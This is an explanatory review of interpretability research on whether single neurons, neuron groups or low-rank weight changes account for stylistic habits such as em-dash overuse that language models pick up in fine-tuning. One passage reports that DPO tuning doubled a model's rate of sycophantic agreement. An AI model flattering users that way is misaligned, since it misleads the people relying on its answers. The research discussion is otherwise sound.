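# Whether Single Neurons or Small Weight Edits Explain the Stylistic Habits Language Models Acquire in Fine-Tuning

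## Neurons, fine-tuning and what it would mean to explain a habit

Large language models have recognisable writing habits. Some often use em dashes or the "not X but Y" construction, and others begin many answers with the same stock phrase. Developers first train a network to continue text, which produces a *base model*. They then train it further to follow instructions and answer questions, a stage called *fine-tuning*, which produces a *tuned model*. A *stylistic habit* is a feature of wording, punctuation or layout that a model produces unasked, at a rate above a stated reference. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, who try to explain what a network does from its internal parts, have traced some behaviours to a handful of units, but it is an open question whether they can do the same for stylistic habits.

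For example, someone might claim that a particular neuron is why a model overuses dashes. The overuse is easy to document in some models. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve tuned models for essays on everyday topics. GPT-4.1 produced 10.62 em dashes per 1,000 words, against an average of 3.23 in eight published human essays, while two Llama models from Meta produced none. The human essays ranged from 0.33 to 17.12, so a high rate alone doesn't show that a model wrote the text. The cause of the overuse is much less clear. Freeburg attributes it to the markdown formatting common in training text, which is an explanation about the data and doesn't identify any part of the network. In a blog post, Goedecke considers two popular explanations, that ordinary English is full of dashes and that a dash leaves many options for the next word, and finds neither convincing.

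### The residual stream and the gated neuron

A transformer, the kind of network behind these models, splits text into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It keeps a running vector, called the *residual stream*, for each token position. Each layer has an attention block, which moves information between positions, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which works on each position separately. Both add their output to the residual stream. After the last layer, the model multiplies the vector by an "unembedding" matrix to score every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores into probabilities for the next token. A model with a dash habit scores the dash token too high at too many positions.

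A *neuron* is one hidden unit of an MLP layer. Most current models use a gated design that goes back to Shazeer's *GLU Variants Improve Transformer* (2020); *Prox* (2026) lists Qwen3, Llama-3 and Mistral among the models that have it. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, break such a neuron down into three weight vectors, each as long as the residual stream is wide. With x for the residual stream after a normalising step, the neuron computes:

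activation = act(gate · x) × (up · x)

output = activation × output vector

The dot products measure how far x points along the gate vector and the up vector. The function act is usually Swish, which multiplies a number by its own sigmoid. Swish leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged, takes large negative ones almost to zero, and dips slightly below zero in between. If gate · x is 3 and up · x is 2, the activation is about 5.7. If up · x is −2 instead, the activation is about −5.7, and the neuron subtracts its output vector from the stream. If gate · x is −0.5 and up · x is 2, the activation is about −0.4.

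A neuron can raise the dash score in one context and lower it in another, so a list of the tokens its output vector favours is not enough to determine how the neuron affects the habit. The neuron can also affect the score indirectly, because later layers use its output in their own computations.

An MLP layer's output is the sum of its neurons' outputs. Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) count 86,016 neurons in six layers of Llama-3.1-8B in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, which makes 14,336 per layer and about 459,000 in the whole model. Researchers have long disputed whether single neurons are sensible units of explanation, though Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) argue in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that most neurons have one dominant role.

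### How a base model becomes a tuned one

Fine-tuning usually runs in stages, which *OLMo-Detect* (2026) defines. Supervised fine-tuning trains the network on prompts paired with responses, using the same next-token objective as pre-training. Preference tuning uses comparisons between a chosen and a rejected answer. In the older form, reinforcement learning from human feedback, a separate reward model learns from people's judgements to score answers, and training pushes the language model towards answers that score highly. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model on the pairs. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward with a fixed rule, such as checking that a mathematical answer is right.

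The DPO objective makes it easy to see how style can slip in. For each pair, training minimises

loss = −log σ(β × [r(chosen) − r(rejected)])

where r(answer) is the logarithm of the answer's probability under the model in training divided by its probability under a frozen reference model, σ is the sigmoid function and β a constant. The loss falls whenever the chosen answer gains on the rejected one. Nothing in the formula separates substance from manner, so if chosen answers happen to contain more dashes, a model can lower its loss partly by making dashes more likely.

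Olmo 3, an open family of models, shows what the pairs can look like. According to *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (2026), its instruction-following version goes through two rounds of supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then RLVR. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that in 125,000 of the DPO pairs, the chosen response came from Qwen3-32B and the rejected one from the far smaller Qwen3-0.6B. Olmo 3 can therefore learn any regular difference between the two models' prose, whether or not anyone intended it to. The same paper found that the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model's rate of sycophantic agreement more than doubled at the DPO stage and stayed up through RLVR. Sycophancy is not a stylistic habit, but the result is a reason to ask at which training stage a habit appeared before asking where in the network it is located.

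Every stage of training changes only the numbers in the network's matrices. The *weight difference* is the tuned model's weights minus the base model's weights, and it contains every change that fine-tuning made.

### Three meanings of a narrow change

People may mean quite different things when they call a weight change "narrow", and we can distinguish these meanings using counts for a single layer. For example, an MLP layer with a residual stream of width 2,048 and 8,192 neurons has about 50 million weights in its three matrices.

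Changing only one of the 8,192 neurons alters at most its gate, up and output vectors, which together contain 3 × 2,048 = 6,144 weights.

A low-rank change is small in another way. The layer's output matrix holds one output vector of length 2,048 for each of the 8,192 neurons. A rank-1 change to it is the product of a column b of 2,048 numbers and a row a of 8,192 numbers, so 2,048 + 8,192 = 10,240 parameters describe it completely. That is fewer than two neurons' worth. Yet it can alter all 16.8 million entries of the matrix, because the output vector of neuron i moves by aᵢ × b, and it moves for every i where aᵢ is not zero. When the model runs, the change adds

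b × (a₁m₁ + a₂m₂ + … + a₈₁₉₂m₈₁₉₂)

to the residual stream, where mᵢ is the activation of neuron i. The layer behaves as if it had gained one new output direction, driven by a weighted sum of all its neurons. If b points towards the dash token, the tuned model has a dash habit with a very short description and no dash neuron.

Low-rank changes are common because of LoRA, which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021) introduced in *LoRA* as a substitute for full fine-tuning that needs fewer resources. The method freezes a d × k weight matrix W₀ and trains an addition to it, so that the layer uses W₀ + BA, where B is d × r, A is r × k and the rank r is small. B starts at zero, so training begins from the unmodified model. The product BA is the *LoRA adapter*. An experimenter can scale it up or down, or subtract it to recover W₀ exactly, which makes it convenient for testing what a weight change does.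 Hu and colleagues reported that a rank of one or two was enough for some tasks on GPT-3, whose matrices have a full rank of up to 12,288. They adapted only the attention weights and left the MLP layers frozen, so the model's behaviour changed while the weights of its MLP neurons stayed the same.

The remaining sense is sparsity, which means that few individual weights change, wherever they are. A sparse change does not have to be low-rank or confined to a few neurons. For example, a change to 2,048 entries of the output matrix, one in each row and no two in the same column, involves a third as many weights as one neuron has, but it affects 2,048 neurons and has the highest rank the matrix allows.

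In *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models*, Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) compared public models before and after reinforcement learning, in which they include DPO, and found that 68.5 to 96 per cent of the weights had not changed. The changed weights were scattered over nearly all the matrices, and in the four models for which they report the rank of the updates, it averaged over 99 per cent of the maximum. Supervised fine-tuning left only 6 to 15 per cent of weights unchanged. In a large model, even a sparse update can change many weights. DPO left 81.4 per cent of the weights in an 8-billion-parameter Tülu model unchanged, but it still changed roughly 1.5 billion.

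Some of this sparsity comes from the limited precision of the number format. Models commonly store weights in bfloat16, a 16-bit format that rounds away updates smaller than about 1/256 of a weight's size. *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) attributes the unchanged weights to this rounding combined with the small learning rates that reinforcement learning requires. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) gives rounding a smaller role. It argues that rounding exaggerates the visible sparsity, while a bias in the optimisation itself determines where the larger changes fall.

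### Four rival answers

The boldest explanation of a habit is that a single neuron causes it. Such cases exist for other behaviours. Shilov and colleagues describe a group of seven neurons in Llama-3.1-8B that copies names from earlier in the text, and when they disabled one particular neuron, the predictions that depended on the group collapsed. The evidence for style is poor. In *Atomic Literary Styling*, Enkhbayar (2025) looked in the small base model GPT-2 Medium for neurons that were more active on Melville's prose than on an imitation by GPT-4. Switching off 50 of the most discriminating neurons raised the measured literary quality of the model's output. The study used only three prompts, and the effect sizes in its text differ from those in its tables, so it is weak evidence in any direction.

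A small group of neurons is a more plausible explanation for a habit than a single neuron. In the best-documented example from Shilov and colleagues, six neurons in six different layers support the choice of a vowel-initial word after "an". Setting all six to zero greatly changed the model's predictions on most prompts ending in "an", while setting six random neurons to zero had almost no effect. Removing any one of the six also had almost no effect because the others compensated, so a search that switches off neurons one at a time would have missed them all. Yavuz (2026) cautions in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* that a group can matter even if other groups could produce the same behavior.

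Shilov and colleagues found groups of neurons for fixed phrases and for formatting, which are closer to style than agreement after "an" is. That agreement is grammar in a base model, not a habit from fine-tuning. An automatic classifier put 42.3 per cent of the groups it sorted under common phrases. The method explains only a small share of cases so far. Groups of up to 128 neurons explained the contribution of at least one layer on 10.3 per cent of new prompts, against 3 per cent for a random baseline.

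Or the habit may come from a narrow weight change that is not confined to a few neurons, such as the rank-1 change above. If so, researchers who search for neurons are looking in the wrong place, because the compact object is a direction in the weights.

The last possibility is that the change has no compact form. The closest worked case concerns toxicity. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) tested an earlier claim that DPO makes a model less toxic by damping a few "toxic neurons". In four models, they patched the 256 neurons most aligned with toxicity, setting their activations in the untuned model to the values they have after DPO. This reproduced between 2.5 and 24 per cent of DPO's effect, depending on the model. The rest came from small shifts across all the MLP neurons. Slightly more than half of the neurons moved away from toxicity and the others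 towards it, so most of the movement cancelled out, leaving a net reduction. A dash habit could have the same structure, but the toxicity result alone doesn't show that it does, because toxicity covers a great many tokens and a dash is only one.

### What "accounts for" can mean

Someone who says that a neuron explains a model's habit of using dashes may be answering any of three questions: what produces the habit when the model runs, what fine-tuning changed, or what an engineer can edit to remove the habit.

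These questions can have different answers. Suppose a base model already contains a neuron that raises the dash score and is active mainly in literary essays. Fine-tuning changes some attention weights in an earlier layer, so the residual stream in ordinary answers now lines up with the neuron's gate vector. The neuron carries the habit, since setting its activation to zero would reduce the number of dashes. Yet its 6,144 weights are the same in both models, so a search of the weight difference for changed neurons would miss it. To remove the habit, an engineer could disable the neuron, restore the old attention weights or simply lower the dash token's score at the output. Lowering the score would work on any model, whatever caused its dashes, so its success is not evidence about the cause.

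The toxicity study shows the same separation in real models. At run time, DPO reduced toxicity through shifts in activation across very large numbers of neurons. The weights changed very little, and the neurons' output vectors before and after DPO pointed in almost the same direction, with a cosine similarity of 0.99. Yang and colleagues also reduced toxicity without changing any weights, by adjusting activations in the untuned model according to how each neuron's output vector lay relative to a toxicity direction. On Llama-3.1-8B, one setting of this edit lowered the toxicity score from 0.496 to 0.241, the same score that DPO reached, though word overlap with reference text was lower (0.196 against 0.221).

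## Measuring a habit and showing that fine-tuning produced it

To test a complaint such as "this model keeps using dashes," researchers can count the dashes and divide by the amount of text. They usually report occurrences per 1,000 words, but for rarer constructions they tend to count per 10,000 words or, in Chinese, per 10,000 characters.

Quite different behaviour can produce the same rate. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, studied the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y" and separated how many answers contain it from how often it recurs within them:

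rate per 10,000 characters = 10,000 × A × B / L

Here A is the share of answers with at least one occurrence, B is the average number of occurrences in those answers, and L is the average answer length in characters. Suppose answers average 1,000 characters. If one answer in five uses the construction once, the rate is 2. If one answer in fifty uses it ten times, the rate is also 2, but a few highly repetitive answers produce the whole effect, so a search for its cause should start with them.

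Even a rate per word can depend on text length, so a fair comparison needs texts of similar length. When Freeburg asked GPT-4.1 for essays of 5,000 words instead of 1,000, its dash rate rose by about a third, to 14.03 per 1,000 words.

### Choosing a reference

Whether a model seems to overuse dashes can depend on the human writing it is compared with. Freeburg's eight published essays average 3.23 dashes per 1,000 words. In *SlopBench*, a benchmark from the company Slashy, Roongta, Gaddipati and Huynh (2026) found between 0 and 0.041 in emails, blog posts, tweets and Discord messages from before ChatGPT, and averages from 1.5 to 16.5 in the eighteen models they tested. A model at 1.5 uses dashes less than half as often as the essayists but over thirty-five times as often as the Discord users. Roongta and colleagues warn that typography and the age of the corpora may explain part of the gap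 they found. Standard keyboards have no em dash key, as *The em-dash em-beds in Congress* (2026) points out, so people typing a quick message rarely produce one.

Comparing a model with recent human writing may instead understate its habit. Dashes have become more common in US congressional press releases since 2021, and *Em-ergence of the em-dash* (2026) documents a similar rise in medical preprints. If some of those writers used chatbots, their text already contains the habit, which makes the model look normal.

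The measured strength of a habit also depends on genre. Boggia (2026), in *Artificial Epanorthosis*, counted "not X but Y" and its close variants in English prose by people and by three sizes of Claude. The human rate ranged from 1.2 per 10,000 words in encyclopedia articles to 17.2 in argumentative essays, so comparing a model's essays with Wikipedia would suggest a strong habit even if the model used the construction as often as human essayists do. Compared with people writing in the same genre, the models used it about twice as often in speeches (33.5 against 14.9) and much less often in informal question-and-answer writing (1.3 against 8.2). Boggia notes that neither difference would remain statistically significant after a strict correction for testing seven genres.

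### Detectors and their errors

A program can find an em dash by searching for one character. The "not X but Y" construction is harder to detect, because a sentence like "I did not sleep, but I feel fine" contains the same words without using them to correct a claim. A detector's precision is the share of its hits that are genuine, and its recall is the share of genuine cases it finds.

Boggia, who also trained an adapter to remove the construction, tested an Italian-language detector for it on 206 short passages labelled by two annotators. Overall precision was 0.45 and recall was 0.52, but precision was 0.82 on the 26 passages written by models and 0.17 on the 180 written by people. Models mostly use the construction in its standard form, while people mostly use the same words for ordinary contrast.

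If the detector reports 20 cases per 10,000 words in both kinds of text, then at those precisions about 16 of the model's cases are genuine, and between 3 and 4 of the human ones. The model has nearly five times as many genuine cases, even though the raw counts are equal. Detection errors hide a habit in this example, but they could also make one appear where none exists if the detector missed more genuine cases in human text than in model text. A proper correction multiplies each count by precision and divides it by recall, using separate values for the two kinds of text. Boggia reports recall by genre, but not separately for human and model text.

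The labels are uncertain too. Annotator agreement was 0.35, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, and the 0.82 figure comes from only 26 passages. Nobody has separately validated the English detector behind the genre comparison.

A genuine case may also be good writing. Peng and colleagues sorted 307 uses from five commercial models by whether the context had raised X and whether rejecting it told the reader anything. About 46 per cent made a useful correction, 53 per cent were correct but unneeded, and 1 per cent were defective. Among 33 human uses, 64 per cent made a useful correction. The comparison is rough because a language model assigned the labels and people reviewed only those for model text. The results still show a weakness of plain counting, since an edit that halves the rate might remove the useful cases and leave the unneeded ones.

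### Habits that change between versions

GPT-5.4 and GPT-4.1 come from the same developer, but in Freeburg's essays GPT-5.4 used only 1.43 dashes per 1,000 words, about a seventh of GPT-4.1's rate. The trend has continued. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) compared 10,000 human articles with 90,000 that nine models wrote on the same topics. GPT-6 Astra used dashes 88 per cent less often than people did before ChatGPT, and Claude Opus 5 used them about as often as people. However, Astra used corrective phrases such as "rather than" and "not just" twelve times as often as the human writers. Druck works for Graphite, a marketing firm with a commercial interest in the subject, though the firm has released the data.

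The Economist reached a similar conclusion about dashes by having four chatbots write versions of its articles. Only Claude used more dashes than human writers, and ChatGPT used markedly fewer, according to *How to spot AI writing*, the Hindustan Times reprint of the study. The higher rates in *SlopBench* come from emails, chat messages and other short tasks, and the OpenAI models it tested predate Astra.

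A claim about a "dash neuron" has to name the exact model version, and a product name may not be enough. *Verbal Tics in Frontier Language Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) notes that Xiaomi replaced its MiMo-V2.6-Pro model with a less repetitive version in September 2026 but kept the same name.

Researchers also need the weights, but models with public weights often lack the habit. Peng and colleagues found 2.4 to 8.7 uses of the Mandarin construction per 10,000 characters in commercial models and 0.94 in human text. Ten of the twelve open models they tested were below 0.5. Researchers can still use the open models to test whether fine-tuning raises the rate.

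### Dashes before and after tuning

According to Freeburg's markdown explanation, a base model already tends to use dashes, and later tuning strengthens or suppresses the tendency. In one experiment, he tested how strongly the dashes persist despite instructions by telling four models to avoid markdown, and then to avoid both markdown and em dashes. The table gives dashes per 1,000 words.

| Instruction | GPT-4.1 | DeepSeek V3 | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
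|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 11.51 | 8.66 | 8.46 | 0.75 |
| No markdown | 8.20 | 4.75 | 0.19 | 0.15 |
| No markdown or em dashes | 3.86 | 1.57 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In a separate run of all twelve models with only the first two conditions, GPT-5.4's unrestricted rate was 1.43 instead of 0.75, so low rates in particular vary a good deal between runs.

GPT-4.1 kept a third of its dashes under a direct ban, which is good evidence of a persistent habit. The evidence for the markdown explanation is weaker. Claude almost stopped using dashes when told only to avoid markdown, which fits a link between dashes and formatting. GPT-4.1 kept most of its dashes under the same instruction, but Freeburg counts this as support too, because dashes are also legitimate in prose. Since his explanation accommodates both results, neither supports it much. He acknowledges a similar problem, since his account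 attributes a high dash rate to tuning that amplified the tendency and a rate of zero to tuning that suppressed it.

The evidence that the tendency exists before tuning comes from one model, Llama 3.1 8B. The base version wrote four dashes in 8,186 words and the tuned version wrote none in 9,241. If both versions used dashes equally often and each dash occurred independently, all four would fall in the base sample about one time in twenty. Writers often use dashes in pairs, which makes such a split more likely to occur by chance. The base version's rate of 0.49 per 1,000 words is also well below the average of the human essays. The experiment shows little more than that a base model trained on human prose will sometimes write a dash.

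It doesn't show amplification either, since tuning lowered the rate in the only model family Freeburg could compare. He says that OpenAI's tuning amplified the tendency, but he had no OpenAI base model from which to measure a starting rate. The tuned Llama had also gone through several kinds of training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of preference tuning.

### Why base models are hard to compare

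Even with a larger sample, the base and tuned models may write different kinds of text from the same prompt. A base model has no training in the question-and-answer format. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) reports that it may respond to a question by repeating it, inventing further questions or adding background. Given an essay topic, the tuned model writes an essay while the base model may drift into a forum thread, and forum threads use dashes at a different rate from essays.

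Experimenters can put a question to a base model in a prompt that encourages an answer, as Peng and colleagues did. They gave each tuned model its developer's own chat template, so the base and tuned versions differed in their prompts as well as their weights. The suppression experiment showed that a change of prompt can considerably shift how often a stylistic habit appears.

Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, used a fairer task. They cut human texts in two, gave each model the first 500 words to continue, and compared the continuation with what the human author had written next. They also measured how much style shifts between the two parts of a human text, and used that as a baseline for judging how far a model's style departed from the human author's. The task keeps topic and genre fixed and suits base models well. Tuned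 models tended to summarise the passage or answer questions in it, so the researchers added an instruction to continue "in the same manner and style". That instruction may suppress the habits that tuned models show in ordinary use.

Milička and colleagues point out that recent base models may have trained on text by other language models. They treat OpenAI's older davinci-002 as uncontaminated. If a recent base model picked up a chatbot's stock phrases from such text, comparing it with its tuned version would understate what fine-tuning contributes.

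### Following a construction through training

Intermediate checkpoints, which are versions of a model saved during training, give a better idea of when a habit appears. Peng and colleagues gave 1,061 Chinese prompts to twelve checkpoints from five open model families. All five families used "not X, but Y" more often after supervised fine-tuning, and the two with a DPO checkpoint used it even more often after DPO. In Tülu 3, which starts from Llama 3.1, supervised fine-tuning added about 0.02 uses per 10,000 characters and DPO added 0.15. In OLMo 2, the increases were 0.08 and 0.12.

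The effect of the supervised step is the less certain of the two. When the researchers dropped answers that had hit the length limit, OLMo 2's rate was lower than the base model's instead of higher. In MiMo, another model family, much of the rate came from concentrated repetition.

They then looked for a possible cause of the increase. They rewrote answers so that "not X, but Y" became "Y, not X" and had five public reward models score both versions. Where the construction was unneeded, three of the five preferred the original order in 68 to 77 per cent of untied comparisons. The same three kept this preference among pairs with equal marks for general quality. Of the other two, one slightly preferred the original order and one preferred the reverse. Reward models like these could push a language model towards the construction during reinforcement learning. But DPO does not use a reward model,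 so the preference pairs are more direct evidence for Tülu and OLMo.

The effect nearly disappears in the preference pairs. Among 271,958 Tülu pairs, 86 chosen answers and 75 rejected ones contained the construction. Among 376,910 OLMo 2 pairs, 253 chosen answers and 200 rejected ones did. A single Tülu answer accounted for 41 of the 145 occurrences in its chosen set. After the researchers adjusted for answer length and the proportion of Chinese text, the odds of finding the construction were about the same in chosen and rejected answers (odds ratios of 0.95 and 1.04, both with intervals that include 1). The audit covered only the Mandarin form, so the models might have learned the habit from English examples in the same data, but nobody has tested this.

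The study makes it likely that DPO raised the rate in these two families, but it doesn't show why. Peng and colleagues describe their checkpoint evidence as observational and propose retraining from a fixed starting point with only the relevant preference pairs changed.

### A habit traced to a reward

OpenAI could examine its own training process when its models began to mention goblins. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) reports that use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175 per cent after GPT-5.1 launched, and use of "gremlin" by 52 per cent. After a bigger increase with GPT-5.4, staff found the mentions concentrated among users who had chosen the "Nerdy" personality. It produced 2.5 per cent of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7 per cent of goblin mentions, which works out at about 78 times as many mentions per response as in the rest of ChatGPT.

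The system prompt for the Nerdy personality told the model to use playful language, which could explain some of the difference. To test whether training had also contributed, staff compared outputs from reinforcement learning that mentioned goblins or gremlins with outputs from the same task that did not. The reward meant to encourage the Nerdy personality scored the outputs with creature words higher in 76.2 per cent of the datasets they audited. Over the course of training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion without the Nerdy prompt as with it, even though the reward applied only with the prompt.

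OpenAI suggests that a feedback loop reinforced the habit. Some highly rewarded answers happened to mention goblins, the model then mentioned them more often, and developers reused some of its answers for supervised fine-tuning. A search of GPT-5.5's fine-tuning data turned up many examples of the habit. That model never had the Nerdy personality, but it used the words more than GPT-5.4 did.

This is the most complete public account of how a tuned model acquired a verbal habit, but the company gives percentages without the underlying rates, and outsiders cannot check them. The company also doesn't describe a training run that removed only this reward. GPT-5.4 mentioned goblins less after the company retired the Nerdy personality, but that change removed a prompt and may not have changed any weights.

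Even a perfect version of this investigation would not show where in the network the habit is located. The reward scores finished text, and training adjusts whatever weights make high-scoring text more likely. A stronger output vector on one neuron could make "goblin" more probable, and so could a rank-1 change to a matrix or tiny shifts across thousands of neurons. These changes would earn the same reward if they produced the same text. The habit's spread beyond the Nerdy prompt suggests that the change did not depend entirely on that prompt, but a single neuron that responds to playful prose would explain the spread as well as a diffuse change.

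Knowing which reward caused a habit helps developers when they train the next model. OpenAI removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI added an instruction to that model's prompt in Codex, its coding tool.

### Comparing predictions on the same text

Many of the difficulties with base models come from letting each model write its own text. Lin and colleagues avoided this by having both models predict the next token of the same text. The tuned model first answered a question, always choosing its most probable token. At each position in the answer, they gave the base model the question and the answer so far, and recorded how highly it ranked the tuned model's token. A position is "unshifted" if that token is also the base model's first choice, "marginal" if it ranks second or third, and "shifted"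 if it ranks lower.

Over 1,000 examples, 77.7 per cent of positions were unshifted, and 92.2 per cent had the tuned model's token among the base model's top three. The shifted tokens were mostly stylistic, such as "However", "Here" and the "Thank" of "Thank you for reaching out". Differences were largest at the start of an answer and shrank as it went on. The base model can evidently infer from the answer so far what kind of text it is continuing, which makes a chat template much less necessary.

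Ranks are too coarse for studying changes in how often a model uses a token. Suppose that at some position the base model gives a comma a probability of 0.40 and a dash 0.35, while the tuned model gives the dash 0.50 and the comma 0.30. This position counts as only marginal because the dash was the base model's second choice, but if both models sample from these probabilities, the tuned model will write a dash there 43 per cent more often than the base model. Comparing the dash's probability in the two models is a better measure.

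Adding up those probabilities over a whole text also separates two ways of acquiring the habit. Suppose a tuned model writes ten dashes in an essay, and the base model writes three in its own essay of the same length. If the base model's dash probabilities on the tuned model's essay add up to eight, most of the increase comes from the kind of sentences the tuned model writes, since the base model would put dashes in them too. If they add up to four, the tuned model mostly adds dashes where the base model would use something else. A search for neurons that raise the dash score suits the second case but could miss most of the cause in the first. The experimenter should repeat the comparison on human text, because dashes early in an essay may raise the probabilities the base model gives to later ones.

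Later studies have applied the method mainly to training for reasoning, so they bear on style only indirectly. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) and *Rebellious Student* (2026) both replace ranks with a distance between the two models' full probability distributions. *Rebellious Student* finds that training with GRPO, a reinforcement-learning algorithm, keeps the model close to the base model at most token positions and mainly raises the probability of tokens that were already likely. *The Imitation Game* (2026) reports that GRPO disturbs the base model's predictions much less than supervised fine-tuning does, and that supervised fine-tuning also changes what the model talks about and how it presents the material.

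An earlier study, *Nudging* (2024), made the same comparison on larger Llama-2 and Gemma-2 models and on OLMo, and found that base and tuned models disagree more often where the base model is uncertain. The base model is often uncertain about punctuation, because a comma, a dash or a full stop can all fit. A small change in the scores there could turn a comma into a dash.

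## Ranking the neurons that might carry the habit

An experimenter could push every neuron in a model, one at a time, and check whether the dash rate changes. *Neuron Persona Library* did this for a different behaviour. It pushed each of a model's 442,368 MLP neurons up and then down, and asked the model "Who are you?" each time. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies, the model claimed to be someone or something other than an AI. Measuring a dash rate takes much more text. At 1,000 words per reply, the same screen would need nearly 900 million words, and for a model that writes ten dashes per 1,000 words, each result would still depend on only about ten dashes. Researchers usually score every neuron with a method that needs little compute, then test only the highest-scoring candidates.

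### Comparing activations on two sets of texts

The simplest score compares a neuron's average activation on texts with the habit and texts without it. The experimenter runs both sets through the model, averages the neuron's activation over each text, and divides the difference between the two sets by the spread within them. The result is an effect size called Cohen's d:

d = (mean with the habit − mean without it) / pooled standard deviation

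If a neuron averages 0.9 on texts with dashes and 0.5 on texts without, and the standard deviation is 0.2, then d is 2. The method takes little compute because running the model on the texts once is enough to score every neuron.

When comparing neurons' average activations on texts with and without dashes fails, it is usually because it finds neurons that respond to some other difference between the texts. If the texts with dashes are essays and the others are emails, a neuron that responds to formal vocabulary will score well. Averaging over whole texts can also hide a neuron that is active only when a dash is likely to come next, because that neuron is inactive at about 99 per cent of positions. Comparing positions just before a dash with positions just before a comma works better, since the model chooses each token at the position before it. A neuron that first becomes active on the dash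 itself cannot have caused that dash, though it may affect later ones.

Averages can also hide a gated neuron, since one with an activation of +4 before half of the dashes and −4 before the rest averages zero. Gerstner and Schütze (2026) present *GLUScope*, a tool for inspecting such neurons. They distinguish four combinations of signs for the gate and up products, and point out that one neuron can have quite different functions in different combinations. Ranking neurons separately for each combination avoids the cancellation.

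Some researchers use activations to pick out a set of neurons that are active for one style only. Lai, Hangya and Fraser (2024), in *Style-Specific Neurons for Steering LLMs in Text Style Transfer*, wanted Llama-3 8B to rewrite text in another style on request, so their results concern instructed styles and not unasked habits. For each style, they kept the neurons with positive activations and took the k most active, trying values of k from 500 to 10,000. They then removed every neuron that appeared on both lists:

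neurons for style A = (top k on A) without (top k on B)

Removing the shared neurons matters because two styles can have most of their neurons in common. Lai and colleagues applied an older method, designed to find neurons for particular languages, to "democratic" and "republican" text, and nearly 95 per cent of the neurons it found for the two styles were the same. Most of those shared neurons probably respond to English or to political talk in general.

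The main weakness of the subtraction is its sharp cut-off. With k at 500, a neuron that ranks 480th on formal text and 520th on informal text counts as a formal neuron, although it is almost equally active on both.

The resulting sets did affect style. When Lai and colleagues switched off the neurons specific to polite text, the model's success at turning impolite sentences into polite ones fell from 79.5 to 65.5 per cent. Switching off the neurons for the original sentence's style had a smaller effect, raising success at making polite sentences impolite from 14.8 to 19.4 per cent and at making informal sentences formal by only half a point. The text became less fluent in every case, so general damage to the model may account for some of the change.

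Lai and colleagues also report that removing the overlap improved style accuracy in eleven of twelve directions. However, their figures for the version with overlap are identical to those for the older method. The comparison therefore changed both how they selected neurons and whether they removed the overlap, so it can't show which change helped.

### Detecting a style and producing it

The weights that determine when a neuron is active are separate from those that determine what it adds to the residual stream, and training can combine them in any way. For example, a neuron could become active in text full of dashes and lower the score of another dash. It would rank highly under either method above, but switching it off would make the model use more dashes.

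Enkhbayar had a similar problem when he compared Melville with GPT-4's imitation. GPT-2 Medium has 98,304 neurons, and he ranked the 32,768 in the last eight layers by how differently they responded to the two texts. Of these, 27,122 differed at the 5 per cent significance level, where chance would produce about 1,600. The test was useless for narrowing down the candidates because about five in six neurons passed it.

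Switching off 50 highly ranked neurons in one layer raised the model's style score from 0.793 to 0.997. He suggests that the neurons may impose constraints on the prose, or that they respond to literary features and suppress them. Both explanations are possible, but the score is too crude to support either. It combines the proportion of short words, the length of sentences and the density of commas, and no human readers judged the text. A damaged model that strings short words and commas into run-on sentences could get an excellent score.

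The paper's other results add to this doubt. When Enkhbayar multiplied the activations of neurons that preferred Melville by 2.5, short words increased by 21 per cent, sentence length by about 18 per cent and comma density by 37 per cent. The score combines these three measures, so the text appeared to become more literary both when literary neurons were amplified and when they were removed. The two experiments used different sets of neurons, but the score may rise in response to any disturbance of the model.

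The effect also changes direction as the number of removed neurons grows. Removing one neuron lowered the score by 13.4 per cent, removing two had almost no effect, removing five lowered it by 8 per cent and removing ten raised it by 10.8 per cent. The study used three prompts with 250 tokens for each, so random variation could easily produce this pattern. The study illustrates why activation alone is a poor guide to what a neuron does, but it doesn't establish that literary neurons suppress literary prose.

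### Following a neuron's effect to the output

A better score takes into account what happens after the neuron is active. The experimenter first chooses a quantity m to explain, such as the dash's score minus the comma's score at the position where the model must choose between them. The gradient of m with respect to a neuron's activation is how much m would change for each small increase in that activation, counting its effects through all later layers. Multiplying the two gives an estimate of the neuron's contribution:

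score = activation × gradient

A neuron with an activation of 2.0 and a gradient of 0.3 gets a score of 0.6. If its gradient is −0.3 because it makes a dash less likely, its score is −0.6, so a neuron that detects and suppresses dashes is no longer mistaken for one that produces them. When the experimenter has pairs of prompts, one that favours a dash and one that favours a comma, the formula uses the difference between the neuron's activations on the two prompts instead of a single activation. *Neuron Activation Modulation for Text Style Transfer* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used a gradient-based activation difference of this general kind to find style neurons.

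The method scores every neuron on a prompt using one ordinary run of the model and one backward pass, the calculation that training uses to obtain gradients. The experimenter then averages the scores over many prompts.

The method fails when a neuron's effect levels off. Suppose that raising an activation from 0 to 1 raises m by 1, and further increases do nothing. If the activation is 3, the gradient there is zero and so is the score, even though removing the neuron would lower m by 1. Integrated gradients reduces this error by averaging the gradient at several steps between a baseline and the actual activation. With ten equal steps from 0 to 3, the gradient is 1 at three of them and zero at the others. The average gradient is 0.3, so the score is 0.3 × 3 = 0.9. This takes ten backward passes instead of one.

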